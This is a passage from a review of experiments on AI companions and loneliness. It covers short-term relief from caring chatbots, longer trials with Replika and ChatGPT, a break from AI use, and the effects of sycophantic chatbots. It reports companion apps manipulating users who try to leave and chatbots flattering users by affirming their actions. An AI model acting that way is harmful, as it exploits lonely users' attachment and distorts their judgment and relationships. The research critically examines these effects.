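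De Freitas now reads the experiment in much the same way, writing that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions" and that the relief is acute, not durable. De Freitas and colleagues also changed the paper's summary. They wrote in the preprint that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", and in the journal version that it "consistently provides momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

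More people dropped out of the companion group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because 20 minutes a day is more of a burden than one or two. The researchers repeated the analysis with the dropouts included and got similar results.

### Feeling heard

Typing to any chatbot for 15 minutes is a distraction, so the relief might have little to do with companionship. In May 2024, De Freitas and colleagues tested this by giving each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4. The first was the caring companion, Jessie. The second was an assistant that would help with any topic but replied formally and without emotion. The third refused everything except unit conversion, basic arithmetic and grammar help. Afterwards, participants also rated, out of 100, how much the chatbot had made them feel heard and how well it had performed, for example in keeping track of the conversation.

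| Chatbot | Loneliness before → after | Change in standard deviations | Feeling heard | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 36.3 → 27.5 | −0.30 | 71 | 82 |
| Plain assistant | 35.8 → 33.7 | −0.07 | 25 | 69 |
| Restricted bot | 36.6 → 37.1 | +0.02 | 12 | 51 |

The companion reduced loneliness about four times as much as the plain assistant, although both used the same language model. This is the paper's strongest result because the groups were large, the comparison group also used a chatbot, and the researchers tested the difference directly. People who used the assistant ended up about as lonely as they had started, so the companion's advantage came from its own users feeling less lonely, not from the assistant annoying people by refusing nearly every request.

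De Freitas and colleagues report that advantage as 0.50 standard deviations. This figure isn't comparable with the Danish average for older programmes, although the two match, because De Freitas's team divided by the spread of people's changes, which was much smaller than the spread of their scores. Dividing the same 9.2-point advantage by the spread of scores gives about 0.3, which still describes how people felt minutes after a chat.

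The plain assistant is also a poor stand-in for ChatGPT, which most people who use AI for company choose. It had instructions to avoid personal interaction, but ChatGPT often responds warmly to someone who sounds upset. ChatGPT's effect on a lonely user is probably between those of the two bots.

#### How much feeling heard explains

To find out why the companion worked better, the researchers used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible causes. The companion scored 46 points higher than the plain assistant on feeling heard. Among people who used the same kind of chatbot and rated its performance equally, each extra point of feeling heard went with about 0.13 points more relief. Multiplying these two numbers gives 6.1 points, nearly all of the companion's 6.6-point advantage over the assistant.

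The same method attributes 1.2 points of that advantage to better performance. In the comparison with the restricted bot, feeling heard accounts for 7.9 points and performance for 2.7. The preprint's text swaps the two performance figures, but only the order given here fits the ratings in the table. The contributions add up to slightly more than the total advantage, which can happen when a small remaining effect is in the opposite direction.

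These figures fit the theory that people feel closer to someone who responds with understanding. However, the researchers randomly assigned which chatbot participants used, not whether they felt heard. Participants rated their loneliness and the chatbot within the same few minutes, so someone who had cheered up for another reason might have reported less loneliness and also rated the chatbot more highly. The companion also differed from the assistant in several ways. It had a human name, and its users saw "Jessie is writing" while they waited, whereas the assistant's users saw a notice that it was processing their request. The experiment shows that a caring design relieves loneliness more than an impersonal one. Feeling heard plausibly explains the difference, but that is less certain.

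App reviews offer some further support. About 22% of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness also mentioned feeling heard or understood, compared with 6.5% of all Replika reviews.

People seem to feel less heard when they know the listener is a machine, but they still feel heard to some degree. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an experiment in which people generally found AI replies more supportive than human ones, but felt more heard when they believed a reply came from a human. When the replies were labelled accurately, the two effects cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

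#### Asking only once, and comparing with a diary

Asking people how lonely they are before giving them a friendly chatbot may hint at the answer the researchers want, and may make people think about their loneliness more than they normally would. So De Freitas and colleagues repeated the comparison between the companion and the restricted bot with 713 new participants, and asked about loneliness only after the conversation. Loneliness averaged 25.6 in the companion group and 36.9 in the restricted-bot group, a difference of −0.40 standard deviations. The effect therefore did not depend on asking about loneliness beforehand, though participants could still have guessed the study's purpose from the final questionnaire.

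The journal version also examines whether people feel better merely because they disclose something personal or distract themselves. At a 2025 seminar, De Freitas and colleagues reported that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling, which involves disclosure, or watching YouTube, which provides distraction.

*AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for journaling. In the study, 150 people recalled a frustrating experience with another person. In one of two sessions a week apart, they described it to My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for ten minutes. In the other, they typed their thoughts into a Word document. The chatbot reduced anger, fear and frustration more than the document did, but it made no significant difference to loneliness. Participants had come to vent about a quarrel rather than seek company, and My AI had no special instructions to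 act as a caring companion. Either could explain the different result. The finding is a reason to doubt that just any chatbot, used for any emotional purpose, will relieve loneliness.

### The case for relief on a large scale

De Freitas and colleagues argue that even modest relief matters if enough people can have it. Most companion apps offer basic conversations for free, while a befriending scheme needs another volunteer for every few clients. Apps can also reach people who live in remote places or cannot easily leave home, and they are available at two in the morning, when a lonely person could not reasonably call a volunteer. De Freitas told Stanford Social Innovation Review that "even brief, synthetic interactions can provide emotional relief".

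The argument holds even if the relief is temporary. A person who feels six points better for part of each evening has gained something, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they feel worse the next day as a result. But the benefit seems to depend on having another conversation, so people would have to keep using the companion. The experiments provide little evidence on whether they would, because participants in the week-long study earned a dollar a session and a $15 bonus for finishing.

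People may also prefer to seek empathy from humans. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* concerns, as its title indicates, the difference between how people rate empathy and whose empathy they choose. De Freitas and colleagues see a related obstacle in their results, since people who underestimate how much a companion would help may never try one.

Lonelier participants benefited more, according to the seminar summary, but part of this pattern is probably statistical. Someone who scores 5 out of 100 cannot drop by 10 points, and unusually high scores tend to fall even without a chatbot. None of the experiments recruited people for being lonely, and the average participant scored in the thirties before talking to the chatbot.

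The researchers acknowledge that all their participants were in the United States and that the effects of much longer use are unknown. They also warn that their chatbot, Jessie, was set up to be caring and that apps built for other purposes may not bring the same relief. This warning matters because the researchers had no subscriptions to sell and no reason to keep anyone talking to Jessie after 15 minutes. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as answering a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?"

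## Randomised trials lasting two to four weeks

Researchers have run four trials lasting two to four weeks, measuring lasting loneliness in each with a version of the UCLA scale. In two, some participants talked to a chatbot every day and others did something else. In the other two, everyone talked to a chatbot, and the researchers varied how it behaved and what people discussed with it.

### Chatbots against other daily activities

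Students in their first semester have often left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 of them to one of three activities for two weeks in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. One group texted a fellow first-year student they did not know. Another texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in as a caring friend would. The rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. Both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day per person.

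On day 15, the students who had texted each other were less lonely than they had been at the start, and less lonely than the diary writers. Those who had texted Sam were about as lonely as the diary writers. The researchers had expected the chatbot to help about as much as a fellow student, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

Accounts of the trial differ on whether Sam helped. In the university's announcement, Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, says the chatbot "didn't shift loneliness". Gizmodo's *Lonely people are better off texting strangers than messaging a chatbot* mentions some improvement among the chatbot's users. Li's (2025) thesis on the trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, describes the chatbot's benefits as smaller than a peer's. All three can be right if loneliness fell a little in Sam's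 group but no more than in the diary group.

Neither the published abstract nor the announcement gives an effect size. With about 99 students in each group, a difference between two groups would have to be roughly 0.28 standard deviations to be statistically significant, or about 0.17 if the researchers adjusted for how lonely each student was at the start. The measured advantage of texting a peer over keeping a diary was therefore probably at least that large. The trial could easily have missed a benefit of 0.1 standard deviations from texting Sam.

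Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found no significant difference in loneliness between adults who chatted with Replika and adults who played word games. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, they recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned them to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing Wordle and similar *New York Times* games. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof, and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. They filled in the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale four times. The groups also did not differ significantly on an 18-item questionnaire on social health, which asks about things like belonging to a community.

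The games were a well-chosen comparison. Both groups typed alone at a screen, had a new daily routine, received the same pay, and talked to a researcher about their social lives at the start.

The groups differed on one measure. After a week, Replika users agreed more than the games group with statements such as "I want or need company right now", averaging 1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale. The gap was similar after two weeks and gone by day 21. Chatting with Replika may have reminded people of company they lacked, or made them more eager to find some. The difference may also be due to chance, since the researchers compared the groups on five measures at several points.

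### Why texting a student might work better than texting Sam

Li and colleagues analysed the messages and found more empathy and engagement in Sam's than in the students'. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an understanding response is enough to make people less lonely. Sam's users did report less negative mood after a chat than the diary writers did after writing, which fits the earlier finding that a caring chatbot brings temporary relief. But two weeks of such relief did not make them less lonely. However, empathy that researchers detect in a text is not the same as feeling heard, and Sam's users knew that it was a machine.

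Li suggests that Sam's users lacked the chance to offer support in return. Students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and supporting someone can make a person feel that they matter. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They could have done so by asking some students only to listen and others only to talk.

A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. They attended the same university and could have met again. The peer condition therefore resembled an introduction at a welcome event, followed by two weeks of encouragement to keep in touch. This is a realistic alternative to a chatbot for a university that wants to help new students, but a poor test of whether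 words from a human reduce loneliness more than the same words from an AI, because students in the peer condition also had the chance to make a friend.

At the end, a third of the students in the peer group exchanged contact details. If all the benefit had come from these budding friendships, an average effect of −0.3 would mean an effect of −0.9 among that third and none among the rest. This is possible but rather extreme, so some of the others probably benefited from two weeks of friendly messages as well.

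The students were also not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. That cannot explain why Sam did worse than a peer, since it applied to both groups, but it could mean the study missed a benefit for lonelier people. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC Psychology that AI companions might be more valuable for isolated people such as elderly adults, because students have many other chances to meet people. A housebound 80-year-old cannot be introduced to a classmate, so the useful comparison for him is between having Sam and not having it.

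After the trial ended, the students with a human partner were the most likely to keep chatting, and few of Sam's users did. This weakens the argument that temporary relief is worth having, because that argument assumes people will keep chatting without being asked.

### Users who saw Replika as humanlike

A chatbot's average effect can be zero even if it helps some people and harms others. Guingrich and Graziano therefore looked at differences among Replika's users, particularly in anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. They measured it with 22 questions about whether Replika was conscious, had experiences, could act on its own and resembled a human.

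People who wanted company at the start of the trial later tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Lonelier people did not (0.03), which does not fit Cacioppo and Hawkley's view that lonely people are more inclined to see human qualities in gadgets. Wanting company evidently differs from being lonely, and someone who has been lonely for years may have stopped looking for company.

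Those who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their dealings with other people more (0.52), mostly for the better. The researchers combined these links in a mediation analysis:

effect through anthropomorphism = 0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

People who scored one point higher on wanting company scored, on average, 0.54 points higher on anthropomorphism, and each additional point of anthropomorphism was associated with a perceived impact 0.30 points larger. The total association between wanting company and perceived impact was 0.29, so anthropomorphism accounts for a little over half of it.

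In an invented example, Maya badly wants someone to talk to and comes to think of her Replika as having feelings. After three weeks, she says it has made her more patient with her sister. Tom regards his as a clever text generator and says it has changed nothing. If Maya is right, people like her benefit in a way that the average result doesn't show.

There are reasons to doubt this. Maya is only giving her opinion of what Replika did. On the social health questionnaire, which does not ask about Replika, people who saw it as humanlike scored no differently from the rest. In the other group, participants who attributed a degree of mind to the word games also reported a larger impact on their relationships (0.33). The games are unlikely to have changed those relationships, so part of the correlation probably comes from people who give high ratings to everything. The researchers also could not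 randomly assign who saw Replika as humanlike.

Guingrich and Graziano write that their finding may be cause for concern, although the people affected mostly reported that Replika had helped. The result may be more useful for explaining testimonials. A user who thinks of a companion as a person may sincerely credit it with improvements that do not show up on a questionnaire about their social life.

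### Warmth, voice and topic

Perhaps Sam and Replika simply had the wrong design. Two much larger trials tested whether the kind of chatbot or conversation matters.

Kirk and colleagues varied warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model as it wrote. Adding the vector produced more humour, claims of feelings and personal disclosures, while subtracting it made the replies cold and formal. The researchers used five settings, from coldest to warmest. Written instructions can have a similar effect, but a user can undo them much more easily by asking the chatbot to behave differently. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own lives or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

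The researchers measured loneliness with eight UCLA items and combined most of them with questions about family and friends into a single score for social health. After a month, social health was 0.05 standard deviations better among people who used the warm versions than among those who used the cold ones (95% interval −0.04 to 0.13). Chance could easily explain a difference this small. Whether the chatbot remembered people made no detectable difference either.

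A second score, for emotional health, combined a few of the loneliness items with measures of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. Warmth had no effect on this score either (−0.02, interval −0.10 to 0.06). A small change in loneliness alone might not show up in these combined scores, but a large one should have changed at least one of them.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of voice and topic. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked American adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants typed, talked to a formal and neutral voice, or talked to a lively and expressive one. Within each group, some could discuss anything, while others got a daily prompt that was either personal (such as what they were most grateful for) or impersonal (such as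 how historical events shaped technology). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the trial and met its rules on regular use, so the results describe people willing to use ChatGPT nearly every day.

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness by averaging eight UCLA items into a score from 1 to 4. They report that loneliness ended 0.04 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, 0.03 points lower with the expressive voice than with text, and 0.03 points higher with personal topics than with free choice. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so the differences are about 0.05 standard deviations. On the 20-item scale, with a standard deviation of 10, that would be about half a point.

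Even these differences may not be real. The analysis covers 981 people, but its published degrees of freedom (4,896) match five surveys from each person. The researchers seem to have treated each person's five surveys as if they came from five different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is. None of the three differences is significant in another of the paper's models, which allows for repeated answers from the same person. They are also not significant in an analysis that adds participants' personal characteristics, where the expressive voice is 0.01 points better than text, with a standard error of 0.03.

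Loneliness fell across the whole trial by 0.02 points a week, or about a tenth of a standard deviation over the month. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped, because the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain the drop. In the one-week experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people without a companion also became less lonely. Without such a group, the month-long trial also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the slight fall in contact with family and friends.

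### Attachment without a benefit

The clearest changes in the trial by Kirk and colleagues were in how people felt about the chatbot. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging it was, out of 100. The warm versions started 11 points ahead of the cold ones but were only 4 points ahead by the twentieth session. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people getting used to a cold chatbot. Moderately warm versions were more popular than the warmest.

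Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with warmer chatbots. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot and less connected to it.

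Because people may say they are sad without meaning much by it, the researchers also tested behaviour. On the last day, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to their chatbot, which would take extra time without extra pay. About 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the parallel trial, where people had talked to the chatbot only once. Users of the warm versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100.

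Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler can crave the next bet while enjoying betting less. In the trial, 23% of participants became sadder about the end of their conversations while liking the chatbot less. The researchers estimate that one more person fell into this group for every 20 who had a warm version rather than a cold one, and one more for every 12 who discussed their feelings with a warm version rather than politics with a cold one.

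These figures are less alarming than they seem. The researchers sorted people by the direction of their trends, so someone who liked the chatbot slightly less over time counts the same as someone who came to find it tedious. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were actually about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily routine.

Results on stronger forms of attachment are more reassuring. Fang and colleagues asked participants about emotional dependence, including whether they would find it unbearable to lose access to the chatbot. The average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week and did not rise significantly over the next three. After a month of short daily chats, many people seem to be mildly fond of the chatbot, but very few seem to depend on it.

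Kirk and colleagues found that talking to a warm version of the AI left people in a slightly better mood than talking to a cold version, by about 3 points out of 100, and that this difference shrank over the month. People who discussed their own lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations.

To find out whether emotional conversations did harm, the researchers compared both groups with people who had used the chatbot only once. Those who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than the single-conversation group, by 0.16 standard deviations, while those who discussed their feelings were no different. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations are a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. It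 is also surprising that discussing politics with a chatbot for a month would improve emotional health. Perhaps the routine and regular pay helped both groups, but talking about problems every day cancelled out the gain for the group that discussed their feelings.

People grow fond of a radio presenter or a soap opera without becoming less lonely, and few would call that harmful. Companion apps differ because they are sold partly on the promise that they help with loneliness, and growing attachment could keep people using or paying for them whether or not they do. Participants with poorer social health at the start found the chatbot less engaging than others did, yet were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. If that pattern holds outside the trial, the number of lonely people who keep using an app is a poor guide to how many it has helped.

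### Heavy use that participants chose

Fang and colleagues put most emphasis on their finding that heavier users ended up lonelier. These users also had less contact with other people and were more dependent on ChatGPT. These findings are correlations, even though they come from a randomised trial, because the researchers randomly assigned the voice and type of topic but not the amount of use. Everyone had the same minimum of five minutes a day, and participants decided how much longer to stay. Their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

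Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness, and that two participants begin the month equally lonely. In the second week, one breaks up with her boyfriend. She talks to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night instead of the minimum five, and ends the month lonelier. The other has an ordinary month and keeps to five minutes. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day makes people lonelier. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, would not correct this error, because both participants started out equally lonely.

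The link was also weak. People whose daily use was one standard deviation above average finished 0.03 points lonelier on the scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.04 standard deviations. When the analysis also adjusted for personal characteristics, such as how people form attachments and deal with emotions, the figure fell to 0.01 and was no longer significant. This suggests that people who chose to talk for longer already differed in these characteristics. The links with dependence and with less human contact remained after that adjustment, but they are still correlations, and someone who sees few people has more time to talk to a chatbot.

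These findings don't show that heavy use is safe. The average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with a companion. To learn whether heavy use makes people lonely, researchers would have to assign some people to long sessions and others to short ones, or ask some regular users to give up AI for a while. Kirk and colleagues came close by running one trial with daily conversations and another with a single conversation, but they didn't randomly assign participants to one or the other.

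### How small an effect the trials could detect

A trial that finds no significant effect is informative only if it would probably have found one that mattered. The usual standard is an 80% chance of a significant result:

smallest detectable SMD ≈ 2.8 × standard error

For a comparison of two groups on final scores alone, the standard error is about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. For Replika and the word games, this is √(1/78 + 1/77), or 0.16, so the smallest detectable effect is about 0.45. Adjusting for loneliness at the start makes a trial more sensitive because it removes differences that already existed. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, the standard error falls by 40%. The lower figure for Li and colleagues in the table assumes this adjustment. The figures for the two large trials come from their published intervals and standard errors.

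| Trial | Comparison | Effect on loneliness, SMD (95% interval) | Smallest detectable SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Supportive chatbot and diary | Not significant | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | Not significant | 0.45 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm and cold chatbots | −0.05 (−0.13 to 0.04) | 0.12 |
| Fang and colleagues | Expressive voice and text | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.06) | 0.11 |
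| Fang and colleagues | Personal and free topics | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.10) | 0.11 |

The row for Kirk and colleagues uses their social health score with the sign reversed, so that negative values mean improvement, as in the other rows.

The two small trials test the most important question, whether using a companion is better than not using one, but their estimates are imprecise. If the true effect in both were −0.50, the average for older programmes, a comparison of final scores would have had about an 87% chance of a significant result in Guingrich and Graziano's trial and about a 94% chance in Li and colleagues' trial. The chance that neither result would be significant is below 1%. If the true effect were −0.30, the trials' chances would be only about 46% and 56%, and neither result would be significant about one time in four.

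A benefit of −0.50 therefore looks very unlikely for people like these participants, while a benefit of −0.30 or smaller remains quite possible. That would not be much worse than the results of older programmes. None of the four trials required participants to be lonely, and similar older programmes averaged between −0.30 and −0.41, often compared with a waitlist. Sam and Replika were compared with another activity, which is a stricter test, although one sentence a day is not a demanding comparison.

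The two large trials are precise enough to detect an effect of about 0.1, and their intervals are far from −0.50. But those intervals describe differences between chatbots, and every version could have reduced loneliness by the same amount. If warm chatbots reduced loneliness by 0.50 compared with no chatbot, the interval in the table implies that cold ones reduced it by at least 0.37. A deliberately cold chatbot is unlikely to relieve loneliness, and the plain assistant that De Freitas and colleagues tested brought almost no relief even straight after a conversation.

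A trial that could settle the matter would need about 390 people in each group to detect an effect of −0.20 against word games. It would need about 140 per group if researchers adjusted for starting loneliness and the correlation was again 0.8. Kirk and colleagues recruited more than enough people, but gave all of them a chatbot.

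## Experiments on how AI use changes contact with other people

Experiments are needed to test whether AI causes displacement, in which time with AI replaces time or contact with people, because following users over time cannot settle the question. Dunigan Folk, a researcher who followed users for a year, found a link between chatbot use and loneliness but warned 404 Media against calling it a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could lead them to use chatbots.

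AI could also increase contact, depending on what it replaces. Suppose ChatGPT fixes a spreadsheet in five minutes for Ruth, the office worker in the earlier CBT example. If she would otherwise have struggled with it alone for an hour, she has more time that she could spend with people. But if she would have asked the colleague at the next desk, she has lost a short conversation and any further contact it might have led to.

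*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out two opposite predictions about how losing access to AI affects people's contact with others. If AI mainly saves time, people who lose access should work longer and see less of others. If it mainly replaces small occasions for contact, they should see more of others.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

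Most experiments on chatbots ask people to start using one. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), study leader Dora Zhao says her team wanted to study sustained use instead, and that taking AI away from existing users was a good way to do it.

Between May and July 2026, the researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. People who kept to the rules earned $80 for two weeks or $5.71 for a day.

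Few participants used AI mainly for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations.

Participants filled in a UCLA loneliness questionnaire before the break, four times during the two weeks, and again two weeks later. On many of the days in between, they also reported how many people they had dealt with and how long they had spent socialising and working. The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group. The intervals are calculated from the published p-values.

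| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 (−0.19 to −0.01) |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 (−0.30 to −0.03) |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) |
| Social support | +0.10 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (0.00 to 0.28) |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 (−0.01 to 0.27) |
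| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (−0.20 to 0.11) |

The later figure for loneliness is larger, but the intervals overlap so much that the benefit may not have grown. The average difference in time spent socialising was not significant, but the difference increased by about 0.02 standard deviations a day and at that rate would have been near 0.3 by the end.

These results favour the idea that AI replaces occasions for contact with other people. If AI had been saving people time, they should have worked longer without ChatGPT, but they did not. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people with fixed hours may get less done instead of working longer.

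#### Whether more contact explains the drop in loneliness

Zhao and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether participants' social lives one week into the break explained how lonely they were at the end. More time socialising accounted for a drop in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations (interval 0.001 to 0.057), about a quarter of the total drop of about 0.10. Greater satisfaction with social interactions accounted for 0.054 (0.010 to 0.104), or about half. The two estimates come from separate analyses and probably overlap, so they can't be added together.

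The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory. They did not randomly assign anyone to socialise, so a person who felt less lonely after a few days may have gone out more as a result.

Participants' written answers give limited support to the idea that people ask AI for help instead of asking each other. In 7.7% of answers from the 14-day group, participants mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as a recipe or ideas for work. In about 42%, they reported little or no change. They described seeking company in general in 18.8% of answers and mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from devices in 9.2%, so a break from any absorbing app might have produced some of the same benefit.

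People with older ChatGPT accounts became less lonely when they gave it up, but people who used AI for more time each day did not benefit more. This fits poorly with a simple theory in which every hour with AI is an hour lost to friends. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, including whom they ask for help. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

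#### How large and how reliable the effect is

On the 20-item UCLA scale, with a standard deviation of 10, loneliness fell by about one point during the break and 1.6 points two weeks later. These drops, 0.10 and 0.16 standard deviations, are a fifth to a third of the −0.50 benchmark for older programmes. Giving up AI reduced loneliness about as much as the average self-administered programme (−0.11). If the effect is real, ordinary use of an AI assistant makes people like the participants about a point lonelier.

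Dolan notes that the researchers had planned for a sample that could detect an effect of 0.30. Repeated surveys lowered the smallest detectable effect to about 0.13, but the observed effect was smaller still. Barely significant results from experiments with limited sensitivity tend to overestimate the effect. The researchers had also planned to compare only the first and last surveys, but their main analysis used all of them. They report that a version of the planned comparison, adjusted for dropout, gave an effect of similar size in the same direction.

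Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, so those who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks may have expected to feel closer to other people and answered accordingly. The one-day break was partly meant to make the study's purpose harder to guess. Two results suggest that expectations do not explain everything. Mood and general wellbeing did not improve significantly, although participants might have expected them to, and the difference in socialising built up gradually.

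The result two weeks later is harder to interpret. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less than the one-day group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. If people went back to their old habits, their loneliness should have returned too if displacement were the only cause. Perhaps they kept up the contacts they had renewed. They may also have been pleased with themselves, since they now reported feeling more competent and in control of their lives, which they had not at the end of the break.

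More people dropped out of the one-day group, probably because they had less money at stake. By the final survey of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. By the later survey, the figures were 34% and 24%. Dropout alone could create a difference of 0.10 at the end of the two weeks only if the people who left the one-day group had improved by about 0.4 standard deviations more than those who stayed, assuming that dropout made no difference in the other group. A gap that size is large but possible. The researchers accounted for missing answers with statistical methods that work only if the available data can predict what the missing people would have said.

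The sample also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week. People who talk to an AI partner every night would probably want more money, and they might miss it in a way that someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets would not. A housebound person who has nobody else to ask is also unlikely to start new conversations when AI is taken away. The experiment is good evidence that a practical tool can slightly reduce contact with people, but it provides little evidence about what happens when someone loses an AI companion they rely on for company.

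### Adding a daily personal conversation

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a French team (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) asked adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and ate more dinners alone than the control group. They also spent less time with friends and family in person, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which gives the number of participants as 12,365.

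The French trial planned in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) also tests whether regular AI use lowers lasting loneliness. It has far more people than the trial of Sam that UBC Psychology announced or the trial of Replika by Guingrich and Graziano, both of which could have missed a small increase or decrease in loneliness. The planned sample was large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. An increase in loneliness of that size could be statistically significant but too small for most people to notice.

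The plan included two rival predictions about contact. AI might help people cope with their feelings and so strengthen their relationships, or it might become a comfortable alternative to being with other people. To test these, the researchers asked how many lunches and dinners participants had eaten alone in the past week and how often they had met friends or relatives. The extra dinners eaten alone support the second prediction. People can misremember how often they ate alone, but wishful thinking is less likely to distort a count than an answer about feelings.

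However, the participants who used AI every day also spent time each day on their own feelings and worries, which the control group was not instructed to do. Some of the harm could therefore come from the topic, as Kirk and colleagues' comparison of personal and political conversations suggests. A group that wrote about its worries in a diary would have helped to separate the effect of AI from that of the topic.

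Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave people less inclined to go out or call someone. This could happen if chatbots tend to take the user's side.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Cheng (2026) found that, when asked for personal advice, AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In experiments where participants discussed a real conflict, an affirming chatbot made them more convinced that they were right. They also became less empathetic but still preferred the agreeable chatbot, according to Stanford University (2026).

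*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines how affirming chatbots affect relationships over time. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations in three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that the chatbots' responses would differ as much as possible.

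All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. Language models tend to agree with people even without instructions, so the neutral version needed a second step that removed approving phrases from its replies. An ordinary assistant is therefore probably somewhere between the affirming and neutral versions.

People who used the affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, not significant). The affirming chatbot also narrowed by 0.37 points the gap between people's inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask AI.

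This is a small change in how satisfied people are with their social lives. Satisfaction isn't a measure of loneliness, so the change can't be compared with the benchmark of −0.50. The researchers also registered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, which makes the finding less secure than if it had been a main prediction.

#### The gap between feeling understood by AI and by people

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that an affirming chatbot makes friends and family seem worse by comparison. People with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by AI, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points for people with the affirming chatbot. A friend who needs the whole story explained and then disagrees may seem like hard work when feeling understood by a chatbot takes no effort.

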